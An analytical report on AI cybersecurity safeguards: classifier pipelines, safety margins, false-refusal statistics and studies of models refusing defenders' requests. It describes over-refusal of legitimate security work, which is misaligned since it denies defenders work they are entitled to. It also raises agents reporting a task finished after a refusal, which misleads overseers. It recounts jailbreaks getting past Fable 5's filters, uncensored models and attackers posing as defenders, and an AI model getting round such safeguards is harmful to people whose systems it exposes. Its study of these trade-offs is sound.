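# Do AI Safety Restrictions Burden Security Defenders More Than Attackers?

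## The claim that AI restrictions burden defenders more than attackers

Companies that sell access to large AI models limit the help those models give with computer security, to keep them from helping someone break into other people's computers. The companies train models to refuse some requests, use filters to block others, and restrict who can have an account. But defenders ask for much the same things as attackers, so they get the same refusals.

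Critics argue that the restrictions do more harm than good because security teams follow the rules, while criminals lie to the model, steal an account or switch to a model that has no restrictions. The companies reply that some abilities are dangerous enough to withhold, even if that means turning away some honest users. The dispute intensified in July 2026 when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had tried to use commercial models to investigate a break-in, but the models' filters blocked the work.

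### What defenders do, and why it looks like attack

Incident responders work out how an intruder got in and what the intruder touched, then close the way in and replace the stolen passwords. Much of their evidence is the attacker's own material, such as typed commands and programs left behind. Malware analysts take a malicious program apart to learn what it does and how to recognize it elsewhere. Penetration testers attack a system at its owner's request so that the owner can fix the weaknesses they find.

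Defenders have to ask about attacks to do all of this. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, gives the example of a defender who asks how a certain persistence mechanism works. Persistence is whatever an intruder sets up to keep their access after the machine restarts. An attacker trying to build the mechanism would type the same question as a defender trying to remove it.

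With code, the overlap is a matter of degree. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle security requests, separates three stages and illustrates them with an old flaw in the programming language PHP. An analysis explains that one function handles errors badly and can write data outside the memory reserved for it. A proof of concept shows that the flaw is real by making PHP crash. An exploit uses the flaw to open a command line on somebody else's server. Defenders routinely need analyses and proofs of concept to decide what to repair first and to check that the repair worked, but some proofs of concept are nearly exploits. Saebo and colleagues had security experts grade the proofs of concept by how much work an attacker would still have to do, then asked the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to build the exploits. In the most dangerous grade, it succeeded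 on 26 of 27 tasks with the proof of concept and on 15 of 27 without it.

Penetration testers exploit the flaws they find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists breaking in, gaining higher privileges and developing exploits among the ordinary parts of a valid security test. Security people call such knowledge and tools dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Anthropic says that context, namely who is doing the work and under what authorization, separates the legitimate case from the harmful one. A model has little means of checking either. Milner and Weinberger, who both work at the security firm Echo, argue the defenders' side in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have*, but concede that a provider cannot take claims of authorization at face value.

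Governments faced the same difficulty a decade earlier. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict the systems that command and deliver "intrusion software", along with the technical knowledge for developing it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the US agency for export controls, proposed a rule to implement these restrictions, security researchers objected. Bratus (2015), a researcher at Dartmouth College, told the agency that its language was overbroad and vague and would damage American cyber-defence companies. Others, the law firm Wiggin recounts, pointed out that they develop proofs of concept with the same tools that hackers use. The agency received almost 300 comments. According to its final rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), the United States went back to renegotiate, and in December 2017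 the Arrangement exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw so that someone can fix it) or incident response. The 2021 rule added a licence exception for most destinations, which does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's authorization. The regulators had therefore drawn the line by purpose and authorization. An exporter can apply that test by finding out who the customer is, and is legally liable for ignoring warning signs, whereas an AI model has only text from someone it doesn't know.

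### Which models each side can use

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can filter requests and close accounts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are hosted. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's control. Hugging Face finished its investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If an open-weight model still refuses requests, people can alter it until it stops refusing. The result is called an uncensored model, and "abliterated" models are one common kind. Users of a hosted model can instead try a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its restrictions.

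### The argument in four premises

The critics' case has four premises:

1. Restrictions block real defensive work.
2. Defenders obey the restrictions.
3. Attackers get round them cheaply.
4. What attackers then use is about as good as what the provider withheld.

Therefore, the critics say, restrictions help attackers on balance.

In *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a Reuters story by Soni and Singh, the security consultant Lukasz Olejnik says that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers keep capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". A product engineer makes the same argument more angrily in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). He describes asking Claude to look for security problems in his own product. It found one with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards cut the work off. He writes that criminals need no approval because they use models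 without safeguards.

Nobody in the dispute denies that restrictions block real defensive work, but how much they block is an open question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "also block legitimate defensive work", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

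Defenders do mostly obey the restrictions. Milner and Weinberger observe that enterprises and professional security teams tend to rely on governed platforms, while attackers can work outside them. Defenders can seek an exemption, but techtipsy complains that this means waiting several business days, handing over a passport or identity card and giving up data-retention exemptions, with no assurance of approval. Hugging Face was blocked but was able to continue by switching to another model.

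*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) gives the fullest reasoning about attackers. Saxe expects them to avoid hosted models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them. He estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind, and says an attacker can remove their safety training and then train them further for attack. Soni and Singh, however, report recent breaches in which attackers tricked AI models by posing as defenders. These cases support the view that restrictions are easy to get round. But they also cast doubt on the idea that the alternatives are just as good, since an attacker with an equally good private model would have less reason to deceive one whose provider might be watching, though convenience may explain some of these cases.

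### Why the quality of the substitute decides the matter

Suppose a hosted model can find flaws in a web browser that no other model finds, and its provider blocks that task for everyone. The browser's own security team asks for help, is refused, and goes back to slower methods. A criminal gang easily avoids the restriction by downloading an uncensored model, but that model finds no flaws in the same code. The restriction has hindered the defenders, who obeyed it, but this does not mean it helped the attackers, who still have no flaws to exploit. Both sides have lost access to what the hosted model could find, and whether the restriction was worthwhile depends on what each would have done with the flaws.

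Some of the published criticism skips this step. Campbell and colleagues write that attackers with unaligned tools face no constraints while defenders lose capability, and that this inverts the intended security benefit. Their data, 2,390 requests from student defenders at a competition, can show how often models refuse defenders' requests, but the study did not measure how well an attacker's unrestricted tools would have done.

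Saebo and colleagues tested seven hosted models and three open-weight models. Five of the hosted models refused every request the researchers classed as risky. The open-weight models rarely refused, and they completed between 59% and 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check, more than any hosted model. Attackers therefore have a usable substitute for hosted models on tasks of this difficulty. But the tasks came from known vulnerabilities and hacking competitions, and hosted models got no credit for tasks they refused, even if they could have completed them. The comparison therefore doesn't show what attackers would gain if the strongest hosted models stopped refusing.

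Anthropic uses the term "capability gain" for how far a model takes an attacker beyond the tools they could use anyway. This gain can disappear even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else could would have helped an attacker a great deal, but a model that finds it today gives them no advantage because every scanner detects it.

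A case from June 2026 supports the critics. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one instance it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous, to stop the technique, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless requests in routine coding. On the company's own evidence, the same output was available elsewhere, and blocking it hindered defenders' work. Anthropic defends such blocks by arguing that a wide safety margin keeps a minor jailbreak from reaching anything worse.

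The claim that substitutes are good enough also weakens the critics' argument in one respect, because defenders can download them too. If GLM-5.2 does everything that a hosted model withholds, a security team loses only the time and money it takes to switch. The critics' argument therefore depends on defenders switching more slowly than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this mathematically. Each side obtains an adequate substitute after a random delay, at its own average rate, and restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when their rate is higher than the defenders'. Commey adds that this does not make open release the better policy, because release would give opportunistic attackers almost all of a capability they have few other ways to get, and nobody can recall a model that people have already copied.

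### Who argues what, and what they stand to gain

David Bianco of Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, argued in August 2026 that AI restrictions burden defenders more than attackers. He took the standpoint of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organization's systems for intrusions. When a model refuses to decode disguised malware or explain a working exploit, the analyst has to do the job by hand, even in a live incident, when there is no time to spare. Bianco calls this burden the "safety penalty". He says attackers avoid it without even needing jailbreaks, because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse.

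Bianco's view of open-weight substitutes is more qualified than his tone suggests. He grants that the penalty was worth accepting until a few months earlier, because hosted models were far enough ahead, but holds that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. He offers no measurements for this, and he also says that the newest hosted models have stronger cyber capabilities than before, which may widen the gap on the tasks in dispute. He wants the organization that uses a model to control its safeguards, not to remove them altogether, and he describes several ways an organization can run its own model to get that control. Cisco sells security products, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists it among the companies that OpenAI allows to build its security models into their products.

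Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, goes further and wants all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes him as saying that a team responding to an incident can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or flagging its account. She also notes that he has built his business around open-source AI and has opposed policies that would restrict it. His company took a milder position, advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident and saying that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

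David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the US President's council of science and technology advisers, objects to restrictions because of competition with China. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes him as a longtime supporter of a hands-off approach to regulation. He sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. He cited 15 critical security bugs that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fixed after American models refused, though SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) traces that figure to a single developer. Taken literally, his principle covers only tasks for which a good substitute exists, so it gives no reason to lift restrictions on tasks that only the strongest American models can do.

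The providers say this is their aim. Anthropic intends to block its models from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, and to allow much of the rest. Its filters currently block far more than that. It expects to block penetration testing on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust, and it tells users on its help pages to expect that a weaker model will often answer their security questions. OpenAI offers looser restrictions to users whose identity and work it has checked. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, similarly says in the Reuters story that the companies should keep the safeguards but rethink who gets access to what, though he thinks the guardrails have given competitors an opening.

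The providers have interests of their own. Both are developing security products, Axios reports, and both compete with open-weight developers. Sacks accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate those developers. The providers also have strong reason to block too much, because a provider can lose its product if a harmful request slips through, while a false refusal mostly hurts the customer whose legitimate request is turned away. After the Amazon finding, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users for more than two weeks.

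## How hosted models decide which security requests to block

Suppose a hospital's security team finds an unfamiliar script on a compromised server. A responder pastes the script into a hosted model and asks what it does and how it survives a restart. Her question can fail at five points, and what she sees depends on where it fails. This example follows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and its successor Fable 5.1, released that September, because the company has described their filters in some detail.

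### The path of one request

The first factor is the responder's account, which determines which model they can use. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to a small group of approved organizations. The hospital has an ordinary account, so it gets Fable 5. Providers know little about ordinary customers. For example, the June 2026 suspension affected everyone because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were the foreign nationals the export controls covered.

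Next, classifiers screen the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes two stages. A probe, a simple detector, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). It passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second stage on harmful exchanges, on variants that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and on attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

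If the classifiers block the question, the responder usually still gets an answer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fable 5 redirects the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Developers whose own programs call the model get a refusal labelled "cyber" unless they have set up the switch themselves. When the switch is automatic, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. One suspicious-looking question can therefore lower the quality of the answers to several harmless ones.

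How much the user loses depends on the task. When Anthropic tested the models on reproducing known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 78.1% of the time. The gap is far wider for building working exploits.

The model itself can still refuse a question that passes the classifiers, because Anthropic also trains its models to decline dangerous requests. Developers get the same "refusal" signal in both cases and have to check the attached category to see whether a classifier was responsible. The difference matters for repairs because a provider can replace a classifier without retraining the model. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of the Amazon finding.

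The classifiers keep running while the model writes, so a block can also cut an answer off in the middle. Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished part. In long tasks, the block may come late. When Anthropic ran 410 attempts to build exploits for known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them, after 27 turns on average. That is a very high catch rate against someone who doesn't try to hide, but an authorized tester doing the same work would lose the model partway through.

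OpenAI runs a comparable check before it returns some answers. The user waits longer than usual and then sees either the answer or a message that the content can't be shown. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says this message does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

Finally, the provider can review an account's past activity. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find its own mistakes. At OpenAI, an account that passes certain thresholds of suspicious activity may temporarily lose access to a model while the company reviews the account, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Some users have seen a message that their conversations "have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which OpenAI lists as an older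 wording.

An account review can harm a defender much more than a refusal. In a forum post called *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a developer wrote that OpenAI had deactivated a paid account in June 2026 and rejected an appeal. The developer said the team had only scanned its own app and servers for vulnerabilities. The post gives only the user's side, but a team that fears losing its account has a reason to avoid even questions that the filter would allow.

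### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of the security work that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported it together with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The list has four categories:

| Category | Intended treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Block | Writing ransomware or other malware; destroying data; evading antivirus software; moving stolen data out of a network |
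| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users | Penetration testing; developing exploits; guessing or stealing passwords; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin | Scanning publicly accessible systems; dark-web research; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find |
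| Benign | Allow | Log analysis; incident response; malware reverse engineering; fixing known flaws; configuring firewalls; asking about historical vulnerabilities |

Anthropic's prohibited category covers activities that are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Anthropic admits that the category is imperfect, since defenders regularly practise some of these activities, such as evading detection and moving data out of a network. Anthropic's classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no malware.

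The hospital's question is benign as both incident response and malware reverse engineering, so blocking it would be an error by Anthropic's own standard. Such errors do happen. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that Fable 5 routed his incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8 when he first tried it. His report shows that the problem existed at launch, but not how common it was. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive work than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5, which was released between them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still warned users without special access that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

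The categories also affect what Anthropic counts as a mistake. Its system card uses "false positive" to mean a block on something the classifier was not intended to block. When Fable 5 refuses a penetration tester who has a signed contract with the system's owner, the refusal doesn't count as a false positive, because Anthropic intends to block penetration testing. It is still a false refusal in the ordinary sense, since the request was legitimate. Anthropic could reduce its false positives to zero and still refuse most of penetration testers' work. Any comparison between a provider's error rate and users' complaints has to account for this difference.

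### The safety margin

Classifiers misjudge some requests. If a provider set the blocking threshold exactly where danger begins, any harmful request that looked slightly safer than it is would get through. Anthropic therefore sets a much lower threshold, so that only requests that look very clearly safe are allowed. This safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and, Anthropic admits, some benign work. When Fable 5 blocks the hospital's question, it makes the kind of mistake that Anthropic knew to expect when it chose this threshold.

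Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch, for two reasons. First, the company describes Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, which makes each request the filter misses more dangerous. Second, Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, and said that the safeguards were stricter than would be ideal. It expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted this so that everyone could have the model's other capabilities.

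On this account, the alternative to a wide margin was a later release. That is a reasonable defence of the margin for users as a whole, because programmers, analysts and writers got a stronger model months earlier than they might have. But people who work in security got that model with much of their own subject blocked.

Anthropic has since reduced some of this burden, partly by changing which requests it intends to block. In July 2026 it began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code with Opus 5, and it has extended this to Fable 5.1. In August it narrowed the corresponding margin for biology so that the classifier would trigger on many fewer benign requests. But its billing rules suggest that false positives in cybersecurity remain a problem. To discourage large-scale probing of its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before giving any output. As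 of September 2026 it charged only in categories where it measured few false positives, and cybersecurity was not one of them.

Telling users about a block also has a drawback. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with another set of safeguards that did not notify users, but stopped hiding them within days. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". With a notice, a defender knows to try another tool, but an attacker also learns which requests are blocked, and the provider may then block a wider range of requests to compensate.

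### What the 95% figure measures

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief read this as an error rate, saying that Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and that his own firm's tests had set off the safeguards significantly more often. Anthropic's figure and the firm's results can both be true, because the 95% figure does not measure how often the filter wrongly blocks security work.

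Anthropic's statement covers all sessions, and most people don't use Fable 5 for security. If 2% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, up to 98% of sessions would still run without a switch. The statement would be true even though the model was useless to defenders.

The remaining sessions, fewer than 5%, include correct blocks on real attackers. They also include switches unrelated to security, since Fable 5 has classifiers for biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. A session can contain one request or hundreds, but it counts once whether the filter blocked one request or twenty.

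A false-refusal rate for defenders would be the share of legitimate security requests that the filter blocked. To calculate it, someone has to judge which requests were legitimate. Anthropic did something close to this for Fable 5.1, when it sampled security-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. This is a much better basis for comparing filters, although the language model could judge only from the text.

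### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

Even if a filter has a low false-refusal rate, most of the people it blocks can be honest, because honest people send most of the requests.

A provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are malicious and 995,000 are legitimate. The provider can set its filter strictly, catching 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocking 5% of the legitimate ones, or loosely, catching 90% and wrongly blocking 1%.

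| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 4,950 | 4,500 |
| Malicious requests missed | 50 | 500 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 49,750 | 9,950 |
| Legitimate share of all blocked requests | 91% | 69% |

In general, if *m* is the malicious share of requests, *c* the share of malicious requests that the filter catches and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, then

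legitimate share of blocked requests = (1 − *m*)*f* / [(1 − *m*)*f* + *mc*].

When *m* is as small as 0.005, even a small *f* can make most blocks fall on legitimate requests. For half of the strict filter's blocks to hit malicious requests, it could wrongly block only about 0.5% of legitimate requests, a tenth of its rate in the example. The result also depends heavily on *m*, which a provider can only estimate. If 5% of requests were malicious instead of 0.5%, legitimate requests would make up 49% of the same strict filter's blocks.

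So a security team can be right that nearly everyone the filter stops is honest, while the provider is right that it stops nearly every attacker. Neither fact determines which setting is better. Moving from the strict filter to the loose one allows 39,800 more legitimate requests and 450 more malicious ones, or about 88 legitimate requests for each malicious one. The loose filter is better if one more malicious request does less harm than refusing 88 legitimate ones. That seems likely if the attacker only wanted help with a script that any other model would write, but much less likely if the request would have produced a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular browser. The calculation also somewhat overstates how well the filter works because it treats requests as independent, when a refused attacker can reword the request and try again.

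### Why the text can't settle intent

A better classifier can catch more attackers and fewer defenders up to a point, since many of their requests differ in wording. But a filter whose only input is the text has to treat identical texts the same way. Suppose that 200 people paste in the hospital's script and ask how it survives a restart, and that one of them is a criminal who wants to reuse it. The filter can block all 200 or none of them, and more training doesn't help because nothing in the text distinguishes the criminal from the others.

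A longer conversation can reveal more about a user's intent, such as when someone asks what a script does and then asks for a version that antivirus software won't detect. But attackers can choose what they reveal, and they can lie about having the system owner's permission. Believing such claims helps attackers who lie, while ignoring them means refusing honest testers. Developers have not settled on how readily models should accept these claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

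Providers can look for features of a request that attackers would find harder to fake. Anthropic tries to do this by distinguishing source code, the form in which people write software, from compiled programs. Companies usually keep the source code of their commercial products private, so someone who has it is more likely to be on the owner's side. People who search compiled programs for flaws are more often outsiders, and Fable 5.1 blocks those searches. The rule is easy for a classifier to apply but only roughly tracks intent. Anyone can read open-source code, including attackers, and defenders often have to examine commercial products whose source code they can't get. Anthropic's earlier rule was harder to apply because it depended on whether other models could find the same vulnerability, which nobody knows before the search is over.

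The rest of the useful information comes from outside the conversation. Anthropic asks applicants to its verification programme who they are, what organization they belong to, what security work they do and how they protect their own systems. It also considers who the work is ultimately for. An account's history also helps, and OpenAI uses it in its reviews.

This kind of information separates users into groups with different malicious shares, *m*. If 10 of 100,000 requests from security teams that the provider has checked are malicious (these figures are also invented), the strict filter would block about 5,000 legitimate requests to stop those 10, which is hard to justify unless the 10 are extremely dangerous. If 20,000 of 100,000 requests from new accounts that have already set off several warnings are malicious, the same filter would stop 19,800 of them and block 4,000 legitimate requests.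 A provider that can tell these groups apart can loosen the filter for the first and keep it strict for the second, without making the classifier any better at reading text.

Verifying a user's identity still doesn't establish what they are authorized to do. A penetration tester at a legitimate company can use the model to attack a server whose owner never agreed to a test. Proof that the user controls the target or has its owner's permission would better match the legal distinction between a test and a break-in. The hospital responder can't provide such proof because her request has no target. She wants to understand a piece of someone else's malware, and the most a provider can check is whether she works where she says she does.

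## How often defensive requests are refused

Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024), a set of tests for language models, included a "false refusal rate" for security work. Campbell and colleagues point out that the test requests were synthetic. Their study for Scale AI, published in March 2026, used questions that people had asked while defending live computers.

### The Scale AI study

The questions came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of students keep systems running while professional attackers try to break in. The researchers analysed 2,390 question-and-answer pairs from three 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. A program searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm unable to" or a mention of company policy. The researchers counted flat refusals, deflections (such as advice to consult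 a professional) and answers that avoided useful detail as refusals.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
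| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorization | 11.6% |
| With the claim of authorization rewritten away | 13.7% |

"Attack vocabulary" means any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". A claim of authorization is a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the security defenders). The researchers suspect that such claims make refusal more likely because attackers so often use them in jailbreaks.

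*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), the lead author's summary for a wider audience, adds that models were somewhat more likely to help when a student described an attack in progress. This effect disappeared when the request also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization. Campbell calls the 12.2% "outright refusal" and says that counting vague answers would raise the figure, but the paper's 12.2% already includes them.

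### Checking the figures

Three of the researchers read 200 answers to check the program. It had flagged 50% of them as refusals, while the researchers, by majority vote on each answer, judged 35% to be refusals. The program matched the majority verdict on 80% of the answers. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed 5 refusals.

The evidence from Campbell and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that their refusal rates are upper bounds. They describe the 200 answers as a random sample, but a program that flags 12.2% of all answers should flag about 24 out of 200, and it flagged 100. Suppose half the sample came from flagged answers and half from the rest. Then about 189 of the 291 flagged answers would be real refusals, and the program would have missed about 105 among the other 2,099, for a total of 294, or 12.3% of all answers. This estimate is rough because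 it rests on only five missed refusals in the sample, but the overall rate could be about right even if a third of the flagged answers were not refusals.

The rates for individual tasks are less reliable because the errors may be more common in some tasks than in others. The program counts any answer that contains "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" as a refusal. A helpful explanation of a suspicious script could easily contain either phrase, so the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis probably includes some helpful answers. The paper's text also doesn't give the number of requests for each task, so the 43.8% for system hardening could be 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

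A separate problem with the vocabulary result is that it compares different requests, although the paper describes those with and without attack words as "semantically equivalent". A student who writes "exploit" may well be asking for an exploit. The appendix describes a test that removes the attack words and keeps the meaning, but the instructions printed there are for the rewriting model to keep those words and remove the claims of authorization.

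Attack words can't explain most of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one, and that these made up fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The researchers also tested how well different features predict a refusal, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attack words and claims of authorization together scored 0.572, while a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. Campbell's summary nevertheless attributes the refusals mainly to particular words.

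The finding on authorization rests on about 130 requests. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests that combined attack words with a claim of authorization, comes from about ten. The rewriting experiment is a better test because it keeps the task the same, and it produced about eleven fewer refusals. But the paper describes rewriting refused requests, and if the researchers reran only those, the refusal rate could not have risen. Models also sometimes refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found between 9 and 144 such prompts per model. Some of the eleven requests might have succeeded on a second attempt without rewriting, and Campbell and colleagues do not report rerunning the original wording to check.

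The study also counts every refusal as a mistake because every user was a defender, which is too simple. In an example from the appendix, a student asked for a "sprayer" to train competitors. It would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. Llama refused, then complied with a reworded version. The student's purpose was legitimate, but an intruder could use the tool just as well, and Anthropic's 2026 categories include password guessing among the things its filters should block.

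The researchers announce a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score but report no result, so the study doesn't show whether the refusals made any team worse at defending its systems.

### Tests that change only the wording

In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They gave Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B the same code and task in different words, and compared it with an uncensored version. One task was to repair 59 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. The first wording was an ordinary request for code review, the second added that the review was internal and authorized, and the third used security terms such as "exploitability".

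The original Gemma produced a usable patch for 32 of the 59 vulnerabilities with the ordinary wording, 13 with the claim of authorization and 8 with the security terms. The uncensored version produced 40 with the ordinary wording and an average of 40 with the other two, so its output hardly changed. This is good evidence that Gemma's refusal training caused most of the drop. These counts don't give a refusal rate, because "usable" only means that the researchers' program could read part of the answer as a patch, and garbled answers fail that test as well as refusals.

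Refusals were much rarer when the task was only to say whether code was vulnerable. Gemma gave a usable answer about 97% of the time. In a related task, however, the wording affected accuracy, which a count of refusals would not show. Asked to name the type of weakness, Gemma was right 23% of the time with the ordinary wording and about 17% with either of the other two, while the uncensored version stayed at 18% to 19%.

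The model was still poor at repairs after its refusals were removed. Only 6 of the uncensored version's 177 Java patches passed every test, compared with 2 of the original's. With ordinary wording, the original produced more usable patches than the uncensored version in Python and in C/C++. Plainer wording would therefore help a defender using Gemma somewhat, but they would still have to discard nearly all of the Java patches.

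Stated purpose can also sway hosted models. In a study led by the AI security company Irregular, three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different preamble (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*). The actions included searching cloud storage for files that might contain passwords and deleting the logs. Security experts judged that defenders would rarely do this in their routine work. So at least one of the two responses was wrong whatever the providers' policy, and the mistake may have been to comply. Linder and colleagues argue that models should judge the technical content of a request and largely ignore the stated purpose, because anyone can invent one.

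### Why automated agents lose more

A person who gets a refusal can reword the question, try another model or do the job by hand. In Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, David Bianco complains about the time this takes during a live incident, but the analyst at least knows the work isn't done. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person watching each one. If an agent detects an intrusion and analyses the malware, but the model then refuses to help secure the machine, the agent could leave the machine exposed and still report that it had finished.

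More steps also mean more chances of a refusal. If an agent makes ten requests and the model refuses each with a probability of 12.2%, the overall rate in the Scale AI study, the agent would complete all ten 27% of the time. If someone could reword each refused request once, and half of those attempts worked, the figure would rise to 53%. With a refusal rate of 1%, the agent would complete all ten 90% of the time without any retries. Real refusals tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, so some jobs would have several refusals and others none.

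Agents often run under standing instructions that describe their role, such as "you are a security agent authorized to analyze threats". If claims of authorization make refusals more likely, as they appear to with Gemma, these instructions could raise the chance of refusal at every step. The effect probably differs between models, since some accept unverified claims more readily than others.

A developer can program an agent to detect a refusal and switch to another model, and Anthropic offers an automatic switch for this purpose, so Campbell and colleagues go too far when they say that agents can't retry. But the developer has to plan for it. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test of Anthropic's filters, reports that a block in the coding tool Claude Code arrived as an error, and warns that one such error can halt the larger session that started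 the agent. Automatic rewording is also risky, because a program that keeps rephrasing blocked security requests behaves much like an attacker probing the filter, and a provider that reviews accounts for suspicious activity might act on it.

### What is known about current models

The three models in the Scale AI study are long out of date, so their refusal rates can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026. Newer models understand requests better, but providers also have more reason to restrict them and have put separate classifiers around them. When Fable 5 blocks a request, an older model usually answers instead, which a program that looks for refusal phrases would miss. Jordan found that on current models, word-matching misses some refusals and flags some answers that aren't refusals.

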